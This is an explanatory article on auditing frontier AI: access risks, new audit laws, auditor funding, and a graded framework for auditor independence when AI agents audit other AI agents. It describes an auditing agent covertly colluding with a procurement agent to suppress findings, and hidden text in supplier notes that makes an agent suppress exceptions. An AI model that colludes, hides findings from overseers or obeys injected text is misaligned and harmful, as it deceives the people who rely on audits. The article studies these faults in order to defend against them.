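Developers have a reasonable motive for limiting access, because a thief who steals an auditor's password can see everything the auditor can. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the work financially.

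Their matrix maps seven types of access to the ways each could go wrong. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access; it does not estimate how likely the attack is. The table shows part of the matrix.

| The auditor can | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read the output | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
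| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because an intruder could insert a hidden trigger that affects every later user. The ratings are the judgement of the experts and authors, who call them indicative and open to revision.

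In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with safeguards. Auditors would log in with hardware keys, and their accounts would expire automatically when the job ended. They would examine weights inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that lets them run agreed tests without copying anything out. Contracts would require them to destroy data afterwards and to report any breach. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and AISI used enclaves for tests that protected both sides' secrets, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in real use.

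The matrix covers only the danger of each kind of access, so a decision must also consider its value to the auditor. One sensible rule is to grant the least access that would still let the auditor discover that a claim is false. To check that the model in use is the one the testers examined, an auditor can compute a hash of the weights inside an enclave without copying them. To check whether training rewarded deception, the auditor needs the training records, because querying the model cannot replace them.

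### What the law requires

Most of the new rules apply to the developers of the most advanced models. A bank or hospital will not get an audit of its own service as a result of these rules.

| Measure | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | From 1 January 2028 |
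| California SB 813 | Sets standards for independent verification organisations, which employ evaluators | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of evaluators | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Requires a conformity assessment, by the provider itself or by an outside body | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026, voluntary |

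Of these, the Illinois law imposes the clearest duty to commission an independent audit. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. A compliance audit can only be as demanding as the rules it checks, and Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws contain few substantive standards. These laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy, which may or may not have to meet detailed criteria. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak policy.

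The California laws, as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Fortune (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the assessment of high-risk systems, such as those that decide on loans, as external. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system with EU paperwork should ask who assessed it.

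The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel and colleagues), but it does not define "sufficient".

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. They also pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. The accord came much sooner than the Illinois duty will, and it includes companies that might have fought a law. But CNBC notes that nobody has settled who will pay the auditors, what they will see or who they will report to. A company could hire a friendly assessor for a week and claim to have kept its promise. The accord would be more useful if each signatory published its contract with the auditor and the assurance level it had bought.

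### Who pays the auditor

Auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

The simplest remedy is a fee that does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this but think it is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They would also ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors, and publish all financial ties.

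Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm needs at least ten clients to keep each one at or below 10 per cent, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms should also take on other work.

A more thorough remedy would break the link between the company and its auditor. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the fund chose the auditor, the auditor would not lose its next job by writing a harsh report. But the developers would still provide the money, and they might gain influence over the fund through the forum. People who do not work for the contributors should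 therefore choose the auditor. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, high assurance already requires money from a source other than the audited company.

Donations cannot fund audits for long. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies. That would pay for about seven audits at the moderate level if AVERI spent the money on nothing else.

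### Cost and box-ticking

An audit costing $1 million would take 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold, so cost is a weak reason for the companies that the law covers to avoid one. A small utility or clinic has a stronger reason, but it can narrow the audit to the few claims on which its service depends, or share an audit of a common product with other customers and pay separately for a short check of its own settings.

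One argument for audits is that they may reduce other costs, such as insurance premiums. According to a commentary published in August (Fortune, 2026), insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would help to create one. If insurers gave a discount for good audits, firms would have a reason to buy them even if the law did not require it. This would work only if the audits predicted losses, and insurers do not yet have the records to check whether they do.

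Critics also fear that audits will turn into box-ticking. If auditors count how many red-team exercises a company has run, the company can run many easy ones. Standards may take years to change, while models change within months. But looser rules let a company look for an auditor who will interpret them leniently.

Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies. It could have a different auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions agree. This check would be useful because the two assessors in the study of rule-based risk ratings gave the same score only 60 per cent of the time. Agreement would not prove that both auditors were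 right, but frequent disagreement would show that the conclusions depended on who did the audit.

### Whether automated penetration tests could replace the auditor

Automated attack tools are a cheaper alternative to an audit. A tool can attack a system every night, so it may find a new flaw within a day of the change that caused it, whereas an annual audit might miss it for months. The tool applies the same method each time and produces a record that others can check. Its results seem a better guide to whether the service is secure today than last year's signed audit report.

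However, the tool can test only what it can reach. It can detect that a forged request closes an alert, but not that nobody reads its reports, that the fallback team has shrunk or that a manager excluded the riskiest system from the test. Like a conventional penetration test, it may also miss a downgraded incident. An operator that chooses the tool, its settings and which results to publish is assessing itself, however good the software is.

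Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, but also to keep open-ended attacks by people, who may notice what a fixed procedure misses. It makes sense for the operator to run the automated testing tool continuously and for the auditor to check how well that testing works. The auditor can plant a known flaw without telling the operator, then record whether the tool finds it, how long that takes and whether anyone repairs it.

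## How independent an auditor is when AI audits AI

An auditor can be independent of the company that runs a system and still use the same AI model as that system. Audit teams have begun to use agents that check every record, where people could check only a sample. If hidden text in an invoice fools the agent that processes it, the same text may well fool an auditing agent built on the same model. Both agents then approve the invoice, and the second approval looks like independent confirmation of the first.

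Professional codes for auditors define independence in terms of people and money, so they do not cover AI auditing AI. Under these codes, an auditor either has a compromising interest or does not. In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading independence on three axes instead: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor and the audited system share, and who could have altered the evidence. They illustrate the grading with a procurement agent that checks whether purchase orders, invoices and delivery records match and flags any exceptions.

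### Grades from 0 to 3

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two sides share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider, who control the logs |
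| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud, with a different model family, supplier and tools | A provider that invents a record before logging it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No learned component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware |

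The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the audited company's own model on the agent's own account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to compromise the audit's independence on only one axis. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, an auditor with the same model misses the same faults, and false records can support any conclusion.

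If either side refuses to disclose its components, the audit gets at most 1 on the second axis. The disclosure must cover what was actually running. In one case Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, a package of safety filters had silently failed to load most of its rules, so its name and version were misleading.

An auditor can reach grade 3 on components without a second AI model, by having a person or an ordinary program compare the amounts on an order and an invoice. But the program needs its own way of reading the data. If it and the agent both read invoices through software that cuts off long files, both will miss what is on the last page.

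The same grades apply when an agent audits work done by people and other software. A model that checks invoices drafted by its own model family gets 0 for components. Whatever the grade, a named person who has the authority to withhold the audit opinion must sign it.

### Signed logs, outside witnesses and attested execution

Anyone who controls the computer that holds an ordinary log can edit the log. To make changes detectable, the procurement agent's software can sign each record and add it to a log with an outside witness. The logging software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash covers the whole log. It sends this hash to the witness at regular intervals. If an operator later changes a record from Tuesday, the log will no longer produce the hash that the witness received on Tuesday.

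The auditor checks each important record's signature and its place in the log. The auditor also checks that each new version of the log extends the previous one, because otherwise the company could keep one log for itself and show the auditor another.

These checks reveal changes made after a record enters the log, but the provider could still invent a record, then sign and log it. Attested execution makes this much harder. The agent runs in a secure enclave, and the processor signs a report containing a hash of the code and settings it loaded. The auditor checks that this hash matches the published one and that the key used to sign the records belongs to that enclave. A valid signature then shows that the record came from the expected code.

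Evidence from an enclave does not show that the code behaved correctly. If the agent reads a forged invoice, the enclave will accurately record its false contents. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, so the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware.

An unaltered record may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, applied the grading to its own records of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a truncated page is correct, and the company could sign it, have it witnessed and produce it in an enclave, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

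Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what set of items it came from, and what the observer left out and why. For the procurement agent, a record might cover all September invoices from three subsidiaries and leave out a fourth whose system was offline. If a record lacks this statement, the auditor may use the record only for conclusions about the items it covers. The audit report should give the share of important records that include the statement.

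Stronger evidence can also conflict with privacy, since a log that nobody can edit undetected may keep personal data for a long time. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting such logs to the records the audit opinion depends on.

### Four faults and three audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four faults in the procurement system:

- **Injection:** hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception.
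- **Duplicate:** someone submits an invoice a second time with a different payee.
- **Rewritten log:** an operator changes the list of exceptions afterwards.
- **Collusion:** the agent and an auditing agent covertly coordinate to suppress a finding.

In the first arrangement, self-review, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. It gets 0 on every axis.

In the second, an internal audit team repeats the matching with another agent, which uses the same model family and tools as the first and reads the provider's logs. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is still 0.

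In the third case, an external firm uses another supplier's model, and an ordinary program does the matching. The procurement agent runs in an enclave, and its signed records go into a witnessed log. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 2. To reach 3, the company would need a regulator or another third party to appoint and pay the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how often each audit would find and report a fault that the procurement agent had missed.

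| Fault | Self-review | Internal audit, same model family | External, technically separate, attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Collusion | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9 per cent applies only to the two faults that the internal audit can detect at all. The internal audit's worst case is 0 per cent, which is the figure to compare with the external audit's worst case of 77.3 per cent.

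All these percentages come from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a deployed system. Suppose the procurement agent misses 1,000 faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor from the same model family misses 900 of them for the same reason. The auditor catches 99 of the other 100, and the internal team reports 60 per cent of those, or 59 faults, which is 5.9 per cent of the original 1,000. In the external audit, the shared misses fall to 50 and the auditor catches 859 of the 1,000 faults. The firm reports 90 per cent of those, or 773.

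The other values are assumptions too. The external audit is assumed to find every duplicate and every rewritten log, because an ordinary program can detect the duplicates and the witness's hash can expose the rewritten logs. The 90 per cent therefore reflects only the firm's reporting rate. Self-review is set to 0 because it gets no credit in the model.

The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find on their own. An internal team that telephones suppliers or checks a sample of invoices by hand might do far better than 5.9 per cent. The model ignores false alarms too, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate wherever someone has measured them.

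### Which improvement helps most

The external audit differs from the internal one on all three axes, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most. Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled arrangements that are strong on some axes and weak on others.

| Arrangement | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
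| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Grade 2 on every axis | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

In the model, a company gains little by hiring an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the company. An internal team with different technology and better records does about six times as well. The regulator's auditor, using ordinary logs, finds most injections and every duplicate, but no rewritten logs or collusion.

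That last result assumes that nobody can detect a rewritten log except from the log itself. In practice, an auditor could compare the list of exceptions with bank payments or the supplier's own invoices. The zeros for ordinary logs are therefore probably too pessimistic for a company whose transactions leave records elsewhere, but they are more realistic for an agent whose actions are recorded only in its own logs.

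### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested how much their results depended on the values they had chosen. The internal audit's 5.9 per cent ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent when they varied the share of common misses from 80 to 95 per cent and the team's reporting rate from 40 to 80 per cent. The external audit's worst case fell from 77.3 to 45.8 per cent when they assumed that the matching program helps only with the faults it checks directly. The internal audit did far worse in every version, but a buyer should not quote 5.9 or 77.3 per cent as an expected detection rate.

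The order of the arrangements was more stable. Ghanem and Al-Bander tried miss rates from 2 to 30 per cent and made the four component grades progressively more alike. Arrangements with higher overall grades still tended to have better worst cases. With the original component grades, the exact order of eight named arrangements stayed the same at every miss rate, but it changed once the differences between the grades had shrunk by half. This is unsurprising, because separate technology helps much less in the model when those differences are smaller.

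The overall grade is a rough guide, even with the original values. Ghanem and Al-Bander took the 64 possible combinations of grades and compared every pair with different overall grades. The combination with the higher overall grade had a better worst case in 70.5 per cent of pairs, the same worst case in 24.2 per cent and a poorer one in 5.4 per cent. Among arrangements with an overall grade of 1, the worst case ranged from 0 to 51.6 per cent.

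Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed minimum grades fare worse. For high-risk systems they suggest at least 2 on every axis, which gives a worst case of 45.8 per cent. The internal team with separate technology and attested records fails this minimum because it gets only 1 for control, yet it has a better worst case of 51.6 per cent. For safety-critical systems they suggest at least 3 for control, 2 for components and 3 for evidence, which gives a worst case of 50.9 per cent. Grades of 2, 3 and 2 would fail that minimum but give 77.3 per cent. Fixed minimums cannot allow for strength on one axis that makes up for weakness on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and call the minimums placeholders.

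The results also depend on which faults the model includes. None of the four requires attested execution, so in the model an enclave adds nothing to a witnessed log. If the list also included records that the provider invents before logging them, every arrangement without attested evidence, including the proposed high-risk minimum, would have a worst case of 0. A company should therefore decide whether it needs to guard against a dishonest provider before it pays for enclaves.

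Taking the lowest grade is still better than averaging. An average overstated the worst-case protection in 92 per cent of the 64 combinations, compared with 27 per cent for the lowest grade. Multiplying the three grades overstated it in 16 per cent, but understated it more often than the lowest grade did. The lowest grade also shows readers which axis to improve. But the three grades should always appear beside it, because a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence measure different things.

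Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, replicated the calculations in October, which checked the arithmetic but not the assumptions. To test the assumptions, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting the faults in test agents and having auditors with each component grade look for them. An organisation could run a small version on its own systems by planting duplicate invoices and hidden instructions and counting how many get past both agents.

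### What current rules ask of an auditor

Three current sets of rules and guidance cover who the auditor is, but contain much less about shared technology or altered evidence. The entries on shared components follow Ghanem and Al-Bander's reading for the first two sets, as does the entry on evidence for the first.

| Instrument | Who controls the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
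| ISO/IEC 42006 | An outside certification body that may not advise the client | No requirement | No requirement that changes be detectable |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | The provider itself or an outside body, depending on the system | No requirement | None in Article 43; Article 12 requires automatic logs, but not tamper-evident ones |
| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit | Suggests testers from outside the project team | Not mentioned | Suggests logging and keeping records, without protection against changes |

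ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is the most detailed about conflicts of interest. It adds rules for AI to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces many of its clauses. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it may point out possible improvements but not recommend particular solutions.

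The standard also requires every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. A competent team might well ask which model its own tools use, but Ghanem and Al-Bander find nothing in the standard that requires it to. They suggest that certification bodies could start publishing the three grades now. Because clients normally pay for certification, most of these audits would get a grade of 2 for control.

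Ghanem and Al-Bander grade self-assessment under Article 43 of the AI Act at 1 for control, and assessment by a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national authority) at 3. Both grades look generous. Self-assessment should get 1 only if a second team does it, and 0 if the developers check their own work. A provider pays its notified body and can usually choose it, which fits Ghanem and Al-Bander's description of grade 2, although public supervision makes a notified body harder to influence than an ordinary contractor.

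The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) helps public-sector teams assess their own projects. Its suggested measures include adversarial testing by outside experts "independent from the AI project team", and evaluation by separate teams to counter groupthink. A separate team may be less attached to the project, but if it tests with the same model, it brings back some of the shared blind spots it was meant to remove.

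This can distort the project's risk score. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose a team rates the risk of wrong payments 4 on both, for a score of 16. After a separate team tests the system, the first team lowers the likelihood to 2, and the score falls to 8. If the testers' agent used the same model as the payment system, the test may not justify that reduction. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend writing the three grades beside each such measure, so that whoever approves the project can see how independent the test was.

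Organisations can ask for more than these rules require. A contract can oblige the auditor to name the models and tools it uses, repeat the most important checks by hand or with an ordinary program, and state who could have altered each record the audit opinion depends on.
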